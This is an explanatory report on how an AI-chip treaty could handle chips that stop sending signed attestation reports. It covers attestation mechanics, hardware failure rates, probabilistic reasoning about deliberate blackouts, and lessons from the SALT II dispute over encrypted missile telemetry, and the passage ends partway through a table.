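# When monitored AI chips stop sending compliance reports: fault, violation or shutdown under a treaty

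## What does it mean for a monitored chip to stop attesting?

Attestation is a way for a computer chip to give a distant party information about itself that the party can check. The chip produces a short report on its identity, software or use, and signs it with a secret key held in its hardware. The technique is already in commercial use. Google, for example, uses on-chip features to confirm remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres, according to *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a study from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Researchers have since proposed that a treaty limiting AI development could require AI chips, the specialised processors used to train and run AI systems, to send signed reports at regular intervals. The *operator* is the company or state body that runs the chips, and the *verifier* is the treaty body or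 other party that receives and checks the reports.

*Loss of attestation*, or silence for short, is the absence of a valid signed report when one is due, whatever the cause. A treaty that relies on chip reports has to provide for silence, because nobody outside the data centre can tell whether a missing report was caused by a broken cable or a secret training run. It does this with a *default rule*, which sets out what the treaty presumes and requires while the cause is unknown.

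The interest is in chips, rather than data or algorithms, because chips are physical objects. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives the usual reasons: large training runs need power and buildings that outsiders can detect, governments can restrict access to advanced chips, and the number of operations a chip performs is a rough measure of what it can produce. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, add that rival states may be unwilling to limit their own AI work unless they can check that the other side is doing the same. The paper's proposals cover only the use of thousands of chips for months at a time, so they don't affect small users.

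### How a chip attests

Designs differ in detail, but the basic exchange has four steps.

1. **A key fixed in hardware.** The manufacturer gives each chip a pair of linked numbers. The secret key stays inside the chip, where software should not be able to read it. The public key goes into a registry, next to the chip's serial number and the site where its owner says it is.
2. **A fresh challenge.** The verifier sends the chip a random number that it has never used before, known as a nonce. Without the nonce an operator could record a good report in January and send it again in June.
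3. **A signed answer.** The chip joins the nonce to its measurements of itself, such as a digital fingerprint of its firmware (the low-level software that starts and controls it). It then uses the secret key to compute a signature over the whole: signature = Sign(secret key, nonce + measurements).
4. **A check against the registry.** The verifier looks up the public key and tests whether the signature fits this nonce and these measurements. If anyone has changed a single character of the report, the test fails. If it passes, the verifier compares the contents with the registry: is this a declared chip, with approved firmware, at its declared site?

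The registry would need its own treaty obligation. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) sketches one that would require states to ensure that every cutting-edge AI chip on their territory has a unique identifier, and to keep an international organisation informed of each chip's location and capabilities.

The simplest thing to establish from a report is which chip sent it, because only that chip holds the secret key needed to sign it. Location is harder to establish, but Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a method in which servers around the world time the chip's replies. Because signals cannot travel faster than light, a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds of the server's request puts the chip no more than 1,500 kilometres away. An operator can make a chip seem farther away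 by delaying its replies, but cannot make it seem nearer. Scher and Thiergart warn that if someone extracts the key, a machine elsewhere can answer in the chip's place.

Firmware reports let a verifier confirm that the chip is running approved firmware and that the operator has not switched off the monitoring. Workload reports, which describe what the chip computed, would be the most valuable under a treaty and are the hardest to get right. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists the amount of computation used in a training run and the way its chips were connected among the properties that hardware might one day report. Baker and colleagues also describe signed certificates stating that particular code and data produced a given AI model, or that a given model produced a given text. A limited version exists as open-source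 software. One unsolved problem is recognising a model or dataset that the operator has disguised.

In January 2024, the CNAS study reported that chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and NVIDIA already had many of the necessary features, and estimated that leading firms could harden them in 18 months to four years. Hardening is the difficult part, because commercial security features do not have to withstand a state that owns the building, the power supply and the chip itself. Baker and colleagues call the record of such features mixed at best, and note that a graduate student with a laptop broke a highly certified Intel security module in 2020. Hardware flaws usually cannot be repaired after manufacture, and replacing four million high-end chips, roughly what NVIDIA shipped to data centres in 2023, would cost about $120 billion on their figures.

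Ansari, writing in April 2026, rates 20 hardware mechanisms from deployable to speculative and finds that the ones a treaty would need most are the least mature. On-chip counting of computation still "requires R&D". He repeats the estimate of 18 months to four years for development and adds four years for the chips to become widespread enough. If firms had started in April 2026, they would have reached that point between late 2031 and 2034. Basic identity and firmware checks are much closer to existing products, though not for use against a hostile state.

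If a chip's security is weak enough that its operator can forge compliance reports, the operator has no need to stop sending them. As better security makes forgery harder, withholding reports becomes the easier way to hide a violation, so the default rule for missing reports matters more.

### Breach, tampering and silence

Suppose a chip's report is due at noon. The report may arrive on time with a valid signature but show a breach, such as forbidden firmware or more computation than the treaty allows. It may arrive but fail the check because the signature does not match, the nonce is old or the registry does not contain the key. It may also not arrive by noon at all.

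A validly signed report of a breach is strong evidence because the chip's own key signed it. The dispute is then about whether the conduct was forbidden, or perhaps whether the chip measured it correctly. An invalid report is weaker evidence, but an expert can still examine which part failed. A garbled transmission will probably be resolved when the verifier sends a new challenge, whereas a signature from a copied key or a replayed answer from last month points to tampering. An invalid report also leaves the verifier without a valid one, but the subject here is the case where no report arrives at all.

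A verifier cannot tell from a missing report alone why it is missing. For a report to arrive, the chip must have power, its firmware must run, its key must be intact, the operator's network must carry the message, and the verifier's own server must be working. If any of these fails, or if an operator unplugs a cable on purpose, no report arrives. Silence that an operator or state causes in order to hide what its chips do is a *deliberate blackout*, and it may look the same as a fault from outside.

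The verifier can still reason about probabilities, but every number has to come from somewhere other than the silence. In the usual form of Bayes' rule:

odds of a violation after silence = odds before × (chance of silence if violating ÷ chance of silence if honest)

In an invented example, a verifier thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that an operator is cheating. It expects honest operators to go silent in 2 per cent of reporting periods and cheats to go silent in 50 per cent. One silence then raises the probability of cheating to about 20 per cent. If honest operators' equipment goes silent 10 per cent of the time, the same silence raises it only to about 5 per cent. If a careful cheat goes silent only as often as an honest operator, the verifier learns nothing from it. How often cheats go silent depends on their strategy, while how often honest operators do depends on how often their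 chips fail, which engineers can at least measure.

An honest state can often explain why its chips stopped attesting, and will want to, but the explanation may expose other sensitive information. An article in War on the Rocks, an American journal on strategy, imagines a US-China agreement built on tamper-evident records of chip use, and notes that patterns of outages may themselves reveal how reliable a country's computing base is. A state with nothing to hide about its training runs may still want to conceal details of its power grid, or which data centres do military work, so reluctance to explain is also ambiguous.

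Some designs aim to prevent withholding altogether. Baker and colleagues suggest that secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved software, might stop an operator from deleting a workload certificate or keeping the chip from making one. If this worked, a chip that came back after an outage could provide a record of what it had done in the meantime. That would help, but the record still has to leave a building that the operator controls, and until it does, the verifier knows no more than before about what the chip did.

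### Three default rules and two questions

Three default rules are possible in their simple form.

Under *automatic shutdown*, a chip stops computing when its reports or authorisations lapse, a design engineers call fail-closed. The usual mechanism is a *licence*, a signed authorisation with an expiry date, which the verifier renews only while reports keep coming. Under *presumed violation*, missing reports count as noncompliance unless the state shows otherwise, which moves the burden of proof from the verifier to the state. Under *time for repair*, the operator has a *grace period*, a fixed time to restore reporting without penalty. The treaty must also specify what happens if reporting has not resumed when the grace period ends.

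A default rule has to settle what happens to the chip and, separately, what the verifier concludes about the state. Ranking these options from harsh to mild would be a mistake because they do not all concern the same question.

| Default rule | What happens to the chip | What the verifier concludes about the state |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic shutdown | It stops when its licence lapses | Nothing |
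| Presumed violation | It keeps running, unless the treaty adds a sanction | Noncompliance, until the state shows otherwise |
| Time for repair | It keeps running until the grace period ends | Nothing until the grace period ends |

Automatic shutdown works like the pedal that drivers of some trains must keep pressing. If the driver's foot comes off, the train brakes, but nobody infers that the driver did anything wrong. Presumed violation works like the penalty for a late tax return. A company that misses the deadline may well face a penalty at once, but its shops stay open.

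The two questions also call for different decision-makers. A licence can expire automatically, but concluding that a state has broken a treaty is a political act, and somebody has to take responsibility for it. A mistaken shutdown deprives an honest operator of computing time, which is easier to restore than the trust between governments that a mistaken accusation damages.

Baker and colleagues note in passing that a treaty could presume a violation in two ways. A verifier could presume that a party who refuses to cooperate is hiding a substantive breach, as they say happens in nuclear non-proliferation. Or the treaty could define non-cooperation as a procedural violation in itself. This is a much weaker accusation, because it holds the state responsible for the missing report without alleging anything about what the chip was doing.

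It is not clear whether any published treaty proposal has a rule specifically for missing chip reports. The closest passages deal with doubt in general. Article VII of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, provides for continuous on-site verification of declared chips. If the treaty's technical body judges that current methods cannot give enough assurance about some hardware, the hardware must be powered off, and inspectors or other approved means must confirm that it stays off. The clause does not require a finding against the state. A long silence could presumably lead the technical body to make that judgement, but a drafter who wanted shutdown to follow automatically would have to add a deadline.

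Other proposals are less specific. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) pairs reporting by chip firmware with on-site inspections that automatic signals of non-compliance could trigger. Either a missed report or a bad one could count as such a signal. Baker and colleagues propose escalating responses to inconclusive evidence, starting with a request for clarification, then focused investigation, more intrusive checks, and a precautionary pause in which some or all of a state's AI clusters stop running while the verifier investigates. The final response is partial penalties, meant to deter a state from building one large violation out of many ambiguous ones. These responses were not designed specifically for missing reports but would work for them, especially where the verifier has *backup evidence*, meaning information from another source, such as a power meter or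 an inspector, about a chip that has stopped reporting.

The gap may be partly due to a division of labour. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) separates an agreement into the rules, the institutions that enforce them and the technical mechanisms, and analyses only the mechanisms. A default rule for how to treat a chip that stops attesting involves all three.

### The diplomatic position in late 2026

No agreement known to be in force in November 2026 requires AI chips to attest. The United States and China have agreed to much less. At a summit in Washington in September, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping arranged a dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Trump also said that his country was "not going to be putting on brakes", as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Before the next summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Washington expected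 the dialogue to bring an exchange of practices for testing advanced models and keeping humans in command, and direct alerts about serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in major military decisions involving AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story. Trump spoke of "minimum guardrails" but said they had not gone into what "minimum" meant, as quoted by the aggregator BigGo Finance in *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). None of these accounts mentions reports from chips. The leaders expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December, but Kyle Chan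 of the Brookings Institution thinks an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

The default rule is therefore a problem for the drafters of a treaty that does not yet exist. But American export law has a small rule about missing information on chips. On 16 November the Commerce Department released new controls on chips bound for foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Exporters must keep records of how a data centre checks its customers. If the data centre cannot or will not supply enough information, that is a red flag, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The exporter must then resolve it before shipping the chips, even if nobody has found that the data centre broke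 a rule.

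## Why do honest chips go silent, and how often?

Honest operators miss some reports because hardware breaks, and engineers have measured these failures in several large fleets. They miss the rest because of problems with networks, software or administration, or because nobody has switched the chips on.

### Faults between the chip and the verifier

The simplest cause is hardware failure, since a chip with a broken processor or memory may be unable to compute a signature. A power cut silences every chip in a building. A firmware update silences a chip while it restarts, and the verifier will reject the chip's next report if nobody has added the new firmware's fingerprint to the registry. According to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025), NVIDIA could add location checks to existing chips through a firmware update. A treaty might well begin, then, with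 a planned interruption across every fleet it covers.

A healthy chip may also be unable to send its report because a network link has failed or a digger has cut a cable. An expired certificate is a less visible cause. A certificate is a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to a particular machine. After its expiry date, other machines stop trusting the key, even though the chips and cables still work.

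The verifier's server can also crash or lose a batch of reports. A treaty with no procedure for such failures would hold a state responsible for a fault in the treaty body's own systems. Fail-closed designs add another cause, because a fault in the licensing software can stop compliant chips.

### Chips that nobody has switched on

Many silent chips have nothing wrong with them. A chip in storage cannot respond to a verifier, and neither can one in an air-gapped data centre, which its owner has deliberately cut off from outside networks. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 NVIDIA H200 chips were in storage in Hong Kong, awaiting shipment to mainland China.

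This problem has already come up in the American debate about chip smuggling. In 2026 three researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published a study of ways to locate exported chips. Tavenner (2026) interviewed one of them, Jacob Feldgoise, in *Should We Track AI Chips?*. The team looked for methods that were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and ping-based checks, which time a chip's replies to trusted servers, met all four criteria. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than pings. But Feldgoise said that pings have "serious limitations" and recommended supplementing them with inspections, especially to follow up leads.

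El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) describes two limits of locating chips by ping. Stored and disconnected chips don't reply, and even in the best conditions, according to CSET's analysis, a ping could hardly narrow a chip's location to less than about 20 kilometres, which may not be enough to tell apart two data centres in the same region. The missing reply is the bigger difficulty for a treaty, because a smuggled chip running offline and a legitimate spare in a warehouse both fail to respond.

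A bill before the US Congress, the Chip Security Act, would require location checks but leave the method open. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says that periodic on-site audits could serve for air-gapped data centres. A treaty could similarly let states declare chips as stored or offline and send inspectors to count them. Those chips would then be excluded from the daily tally of unexplained silences. The declarations would be only as reliable as the inspections, and counting 600,000 chips would be a large task.

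### Attacks by outsiders

A third party can also interrupt monitoring without the operator's help. NVIDIA's DCGM Exporter is a widely used program that reports the health and use of GPUs, the usual type of AI chip. On 8 October 2026 the security firm Lava disclosed that an attacker could crash the program without logging in, according to The Vanguard USA (2026). The flaw was already public. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-47483* (2026), an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, dates from 28 July and rates the flaw's severity at 8.2 out of 10.

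The attacker floods a diagnostic page with requests until the server runs short of memory or processing power, according to *NVIDIA DCGM Exporter*, a notice from Uganda's computer emergency team, CERT.UG. The exporter then hangs or crashes, and the operator loses its monitoring and alerts. The program is meant for internal use, but outsiders can often reach it, sometimes without a password, according to Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. Lava's global sample contained more than 12,000 GPUs belonging to nearly 300 organisations.

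Sources disagree about which version fixes the flaw. The Vanguard USA lists version 4.8.2 as the fix, while AhnLab's *Security Update Advisory for NVIDIA (Networking Bluefield ConnectX) Products* (2026) lists versions up to and including 4.8.2 as affected. If AhnLab, a South Korean security company, is right, an operator who installed that version in good faith is still exposed. NVIDIA's competitor AMD has had a similar problem with its own metrics exporter. A flaw that AMD rates as critical could let a remote attacker change a GPU's configuration and perhaps put it out of service.

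These flaws show that an outsider may be able to cut off information about a chip without touching it, but not that anyone can block attestation, since neither program signs compliance reports. Attestation software has to receive the verifier's challenges from outside the building, so it would need similar protection to keep a hostile third state from making an honest state look guilty.

### How often hardware fails

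Cui (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, studied two and a half years of errors on Delta, a large computing system with NVIDIA A40, A100 and H100 chips. GPU memory went more than 30 times longer between errors than the rest of the GPU hardware. The most fragile component was the GPU System Processor, a small controller inside the chip. If a treaty's reporting software depended on that controller, its faults would cause missing reports. Cui also projected that larger systems would need 5 to 20 per cent more chips than their work requires, to cover for those that are out of service. A fleet of 100,000 would therefore include thousands of spares, which may be idle or off on any given day.

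*Adaptive Fault Injection Planning for Multi-Layer Self-Healing AI Infrastructure* (2026) cites a study of shared GPU clusters in which memory errors and scheduling failures interrupted work the most. This does not necessarily contradict Cui, who compared the time between errors, while the other study looked at interrupted jobs. The paper also cites older studies of disks and memory that together found real failure rates well above manufacturers' specifications. A treaty body would therefore be unwise to take its expected fault rate from the chips' seller.

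It could measure the rate instead. The same paper mentions an analysis of 11 months of records from two clusters, covering more than 150 million GPU hours, or the equivalent of about 18,700 chips running continuously for that period.

Published failure rates are hard to compare because they count different things. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) collects figures for a 3,000-GPU cluster, for Alibaba's network, and for Meta's training run of an older model, OPT-175B, on 992 A100 chips. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM's figures for its AI infrastructure and notes that many of the failures needed repair by the vendor. The last column below gives each figure as a yearly rate, calculated by simple multiplication.

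| What failed | Reported rate | Approximate yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000-GPU cluster | One failure every 56.6 hours at best | At least 5 per 100 chips |
| IBM's AI hardware | 2–5 per cent a month | 24–60 per 100 units |
| Meta's OPT-175B run | More than 105 restarts in about 60 days | At least 64 restarts per 100 chips |
| Alibaba's links from servers to rack switches | 0.057 per cent a month | 0.7 per 100 links |
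| Alibaba's rack switches | 0.051 per cent a month | 0.6 per 100 switches |

Meta's high rate overstates how many chips broke, because software bugs also cause restarts, and IBM's may include failures in other parts of a server. Newer chips are not always more reliable. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* reports that an H100 runs less than a third as long between memory errors as the older A100. The available figures range from about 5 per cent a year to several times that, so a verifier would not find a single agreed number.

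### Broken chips and missed reports

All of these figures count equipment failures. Treaty verification depends on how often a valid report fails to arrive, and equipment failure is only a proxy for that, possibly a poor one. The two rates can differ in either direction. A chip with a faulty connection to its neighbours may ruin a training run and still sign its reports on time, while a chip in perfect condition will miss its report if a certificate lapses.

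A commercial system may soon provide something better. On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA said it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Neoclouds are companies that specialise in renting out AI computing power. The tool already covers more than 100,000 GPUs (TechRadar, *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*). A program on each server collects data and sends it to a cloud service that NVIDIA runs, and the tool also performs attestation on the two newest generations of chip, Blackwell and Vera Rubin (TecnoAndroid, 2026, *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri*).

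The logs of such a service should show how often healthy chips miss a report, and for how long. These measurements would replace guesses about certificates and updates, but they would not settle the matter for a treaty, because these operators are NVIDIA's customers and have no obvious reason to stop an entire site from reporting. According to TechRadar, NVIDIA has not disclosed any penalty for operators who fail to comply, so it too has yet to announce a default rule.

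### Twenty-five silent chips a day

Suppose a state declares 100,000 chips and 9 per cent of them fail in a year, a rate above the minimum for the 3,000-GPU cluster and well below IBM's. That is 9,000 failures a year, or about 25 a day. If the failures are independent, meaning that one chip's fault makes another's no more likely, the standard deviation of the daily count is roughly the square root of the average, about 5. Between 20 and 30 chips would then stop reporting on nearly three days in four.

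Suppose the operator hides ten chips by letting them stop reporting. The verifier counts about 35 silent chips that day instead of 25. Faults alone would push the count that high on about ten days a year, so the verifier has learned very little. If the operator spreads the ten over a week, they are even harder to detect, because the verifier already expects about 173 failures that week, with a standard deviation of 13, and ten more is within normal variation.

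Hiding ten more chips every day is riskier for the operator. After 30 days the verifier expects about 740 silences, with a standard deviation of 27, but has counted 1,040. It can be sure that something is wrong only if it is sure that the annual failure rate of honest chips is 9 per cent. Over a year the operator would hide 3,650 chips, and the verifier would count as many silences as in an honest fleet with a failure rate of 12.7 per cent. The published figures cannot rule out that rate. Baker and colleagues think a treaty should cover activity on this scale, with thousands of chips used for months.

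The treaty body could build its own record of chip failures, but an operator who cheated from the first day would inflate that record as well. A better check is for inspectors to ask to see the failed chips, which can still be identified by their serial numbers.

Real faults are not fully independent, which makes the verifier's job harder. Suppose each rack switch is the only outside connection for 128 chips. At Alibaba's failure rate, a fleet of 100,000 chips would lose about five switches a year. These failures add fewer than two silent chips to the daily average, but because the chips go silent 128 at a time, the standard deviation rises from 5 to about 15. A verifier who still assumed a standard deviation of 5 would consider an ordinary switch failure practically impossible. Operators can reduce the problem by using two switches per rack, as Alibaba does.

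### What one silence proves

The same fault rate can be used in Bayes' rule to judge a single silent chip. Suppose that a cheating operator silences each offending chip one day in ten. If hardware faults are the only innocent cause of silence, an honest chip has about a 0.025 per cent chance of falling silent on any given day (9 per cent divided by 365). Suppose instead that updates, network faults, certificate problems and other innocent causes raise that chance to 1 per cent. The table gives the probability that a chip is cheating after it misses one daily report.

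| Suspicion beforehand | If 0.025 per cent of honest chips go silent each day | If 1 per cent do |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 per cent | 29 per cent | 1 per cent |
| 1 per cent | 80 per cent | 9 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 98 per cent | 53 per cent |

In the middle row, 1 per cent of the 100,000 chips, or 1,000, are cheating, and 100 of those go silent today. If only hardware faults silence honest chips, about 25 of the 99,000 honest chips also go silent, so 100 of the 125 silent chips, or 80 per cent, are cheating. If innocent causes of every kind silence 1 per cent of the honest chips, 990 of them go silent, and the cheating share falls to 9 per cent. In that case, a verifier who mistook the hardware failure rate for the rate of missed reports would put the chance that a silent chip is cheating at 80 per cent instead of 9.

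Prior suspicion matters as much and is harder to measure. Two governments could agree on every engineering fact about a silent chip and still put the chance of cheating at 1 per cent and 53 per cent, because one trusted the operator and the other did not. The daily number of silent chips provides a partial check on this suspicion. If hardware faults were the only innocent cause and 1 per cent of chips were cheating in this way, about 125 would fall silent each day. A verifier who assumed that 1 per cent but counted only 25 silent chips started with too much suspicion, at least of cheating that silences chips that often.

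### Ten thousand at once

If 10,000 of the 100,000 chips stop reporting at the same moment, independent faults cannot be the reason. The count is about 2,000 standard deviations above the average, and even a switch failure explains only a small part of it. The silence must have a shared cause, which may be an outage or a deliberate blackout.

When a whole site goes silent, the verifier cannot use chip failure rates to tell an innocent outage from a deliberate blackout. It needs to know how often honest operators lose a whole site at once. Suppose it expects one such outage a year in this state, and one deliberate blackout every 50 years. The probability that a silence is deliberate is then about 2 per cent. If the state's data centres are built well enough that innocent outages of this size happen only once every ten years, the probability is about 17 per cent. A state that invests in spare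 cables and backup power will therefore have fewer outages, but each one will look more suspicious.

The pattern of silence can narrow down the cause. If chips in several rival states stop reporting together, the verifier should look first at its own server, or at a certificate the chips all share. Every chip under Fleet Intelligence reports to a cloud service run by one company, so a failure there could silence more than 100,000 chips in many countries. A flaw in shared software may affect unrelated operators within days of its disclosure. A cut cable should interrupt other traffic on the same route, and a local grid failure should affect neighbouring sites.

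A power meter could directly test the claim that chips went silent because they lost power, since 10,000 high-end chips at work draw several megawatts and chips without power draw none. It would not help test a claim that a network cable was cut, because honest chips behind the cut would also keep computing and drawing power.

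## What did the SALT II dispute over encrypted missile telemetry show?

The SALT II dispute is one well-documented case of a state withholding data that its rival used to check a treaty. SALT II, which came out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, capped US and Soviet long-range missiles and bombers. In 1978 the Soviet Union encoded the radio signals from some of its missile tests, and the United States complained that it could no longer check those limits. The two governments argued about the signals for nearly eight years and never agreed on whether the encoding broke the treaty.

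Bad relations between the United States and the Soviet Union explain part of this failure. But the treaty also banned encryption only when it impeded verification, and the United States could not prove that it did without revealing how well its own intelligence equipment worked. A treaty on AI chips that copied this wording would have the same problem.

### What the signals revealed

Telemetry is the data that a missile radios to engineers on the ground during a test flight. Anyone who intercepts uncoded telemetry can learn about the missile's size and accuracy, according to *Soviet test coding stymies U.S. monitoring efforts* (Gertz 1985, Washington Times). *Despite Earlier American Complaints, Soviet Encoded Missile Test Signals* (Kaiser 1979, Washington Post) describes more than 1,000 channels of information on every part of the rocket and warhead, while *Soviets Push Telemetry Bypass*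 (Robinson 1979) puts the number at about 50. The two figures probably refer to different things, since one radio channel can carry many measurements.

Outside analysts could use the measurements to estimate the missile's mass. They could estimate an engine's thrust from how fast it burned fuel, then divide the thrust by the acceleration recorded by the missile's own instruments to get the missile's mass at that moment. An American official told Robinson that without the fuel-flow readings it would be hard to work out the missile's range, launch-weight or throw-weight (roughly the weight of everything it carries to the target).

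SALT II depended on these numbers. Each side could test and deploy only one new type of "light" intercontinental missile. According to a White House fact sheet published by the Reagan Library (1984), a missile counted as new if it differed from an existing one by more than 5 per cent in length, diameter, launch-weight or throw-weight, or if it had a different number of stages or type of propellant. For existing types that carried a single warhead, the part that re-entered the atmosphere had to make up at least half the throw-weight, so that nobody could quickly convert the missile to carry several. A satellite photograph can show a missile's length but not its throw-weight.

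Both sides also intercepted telemetry for military reasons. It helped them judge how dangerous a missile was and design defences against it, as Gertz notes. A state that intended to obey every limit in SALT II still had a reason to encrypt the telemetry from its tests.

### A ban that depended on its effect

The National Academies' *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* reprints SALT II with its agreed notes. Under Article XV, each side checked the other's compliance using "national technical means", a diplomatic term for its own satellites, listening posts and other intelligence equipment. The article barred both sides from interfering with that equipment and, in paragraph 3, from using "deliberate concealment measures which impede verification".

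A note called the Second Common Understanding applied that paragraph's rule to telemetry. Each side was "free to use various methods of transmitting telemetric information during testing, including its encryption", but neither could engage in "deliberate denial of telemetric information" whenever this impeded verification of compliance with the treaty.

An accuser therefore had to show that the encoding impeded verification and was intended to do so. Another note defined deliberate concealment as measures carried out "deliberately to hinder or deliberately to impede verification", so a state could admit that it had encoded a test's telemetry on purpose but claim a different purpose, such as protecting data on missile accuracy. According to Robinson, Soviet negotiators cited accuracy data, which had no bearing on verification, as an example of what they should be free to encrypt.

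Proving that encryption impeded verification was even harder, because the evidence was inside the coded signal. In an invented example, an existing missile has a throw-weight of 1,000 kilograms, so a successor counts as a new type if it can throw more than 1,050 kilograms or less than 950. With full telemetry, American analysts estimate the successor's throw-weight at 1,100 kilograms, give or take 30, and can call it a new type. With the fuel-flow readings encoded, they estimate 1,100, give or take 150. The true figure could be anything from 950 to 1,250, which includes the whole permitted range. The encoding has impeded verification, but proving it requires knowing both margins of error.

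A member of the American delegation, probably Lieutenant General Edward Rowny, had a different objection. In an interview for the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs*, he called the compromise of December 1978 a "Catch 22". The Soviets promised not to encode information that the treaty's provisions covered, and then, he said, refused to include what the Americans wanted in those provisions. Broader provisions would have met this objection, but they would not have helped an accuser prove that encryption impeded verification of the limits the treaty did contain.

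Under Article XVII, the Standing Consultative Commission was also to consider cases of "unintended impeding of verification". The two governments had set up this joint body in 1972 to discuss compliance. The article set no deadline for an answer, created no presumption in the meantime and attached no consequence to a disagreement. SALT II thus had no default rule for judging a state that encoded its telemetry while a dispute was unresolved, and the missile tests went on.

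### From the July test to the signing

Moscow had encoded telemetry before SALT II. According to Robinson, the United States raised the matter in the Commission under the first SALT agreement, and the Soviets stopped until the tests of the late 1970s. He gives no date for the complaint, and Kaiser reports that Soviet rocket telemetry was uncoded until July 1978. If Robinson is right, private consultation worked at least once without a clause on encryption.

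On 29 July 1978 the Soviets tested an SS-18, their largest modern missile, and encoded the telemetry (test data) from its re-entry vehicle, the part that carries the warhead back into the atmosphere. In October, during Secretary of State Cyrus Vance's visit to Moscow, they turned down an American proposal for a written understanding on which test data a state could encode. Beecher (1978) reports in *CIA Warns of Need to Block Cheating* that Stansfield Turner, the director of the CIA, then pushed for a ban on all encoding of telemetry. Turner had warned the White House that without a ban he would feel obliged to tell the Senate how hard the treaty would be to verify. The threat was serious because the treaty needed the Senate's consent.

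On 22 December, Vance (1978) reported in *Telegram From Secretary of State Vance to the Department of State* that he had proposed a joint principle to the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, against any denial of telemetry that impedes verification. Gromyko said the Soviet wording already created an obligation, and that disputes about it could go to the Commission. He had not yet acknowledged that withholding telemetry could impede verification, or withdrawn the Soviet claim that telemetry was irrelevant to it. The Soviets had encoded the telemetry from another SS-18 test on 21 December, during the talks.

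The next day Vance told Gromyko that the encoding of 29 July would impede verification even under the Soviet wording. Vance reported in *Message From Secretary of State Vance to President Carter* (1978) that Gromyko "did not contradict" him. Gromyko also accepted the modified language and said he would recommend it to the Politburo.

This was the closest the two sides came to agreeing on a concrete example of forbidden encryption, and it rested on Gromyko not objecting in a mostly private conversation. State Department historians found no other record of the meeting. The treaty did not include the example. If it had, later American officials could have compared each new test with a case that both sides had already agreed was a breach.

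In April 1979 the Soviets encoded another SS-18 test. A journalist at the White House asked about the encoding of 29 of the 31 radio channels, and officials declined to answer. Privately, they told Kaiser that the test did not matter. It involved an old missile that the United States could recognise even with some of its telemetry encoded, and Moscow had since accepted that SALT II would prohibit encoding relevant data from new or modified missiles.

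A Senate aide who opposed the treaty asked Kaiser how Washington could be sure that a test involved an old missile if the encoding hid some of the telling details. The objection was fair, because under the American position encryption mattered in some tests and not in others, and an observer might need the encoded data to tell them apart. American officials believed that spy satellites and other equipment could fill the gap, so their confidence about the April test came from backup evidence rather than the telemetry.

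That evidence became scarcer in early 1979, when the United States lost listening stations in Iran that had monitored Soviet test launches around the clock. The Carter administration hoped to replace them with U-2 aircraft, but Robinson's sources doubted that a plane could match a ground station, and a plane would need warning of each test. Such losses complicate a rule that depends on whether encoding impedes verification. Encoding that does little harm while a verifier has good stations in Iran may do a great deal once it loses them, so a revolution in a third country could turn the sender's unchanged conduct into a violation.

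### Accusation and denial

Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II in Vienna on 18 June 1979, but the United States never ratified it. In 1980 Carter announced that the United States would comply as long as the Soviet Union did, and Brezhnev made a similar statement, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*. Ronald Reagan said in May 1982 that he would not undercut the agreement if the Soviets showed equal restraint.

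The Soviet Union increased its encoding of missile telemetry, though by how much is uncertain. Miller, who taught defence studies at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, criticised many of Reagan's accusations against Moscow in *SALT Shakers* (1985), but had "little doubt" that the Soviets had encoded significantly more of their telemetry since 1981. A list of alleged violations in the Congressional Record puts the encoded share at 95 to 100 per cent for some missiles, but it comes from a partisan submission. The treaty set no permitted percentage, so a state could legally encode 95 per cent of its data if the other 5 per cent was enough to check the treaty's limits.

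In January 1984 the Reagan administration formally found that Soviet encryption violated SALT II. According to the Reagan Library's fact sheet, both states had a legal duty not to defeat the purpose of the treaty they had signed, until Washington made clear in 1981 that it would not ratify. Under this interpretation, the same encryption was a legal violation before that point and a breach of a political commitment afterward.

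Two White House directives titled *Soviet Noncompliance with Arms Control Agreements*, issued in February and December 1985, repeated the finding. Both also dealt with the SS-25, a single-warhead missile that the Soviets described as a modernised version of the old SS-13 and the Americans regarded as a forbidden second new type.

| Date of finding | Encryption of telemetry | SS-25 as a second new type |
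|---|---|---|
| January 1984 | Violation | Probable violation, on "somewhat ambiguous" evidence |
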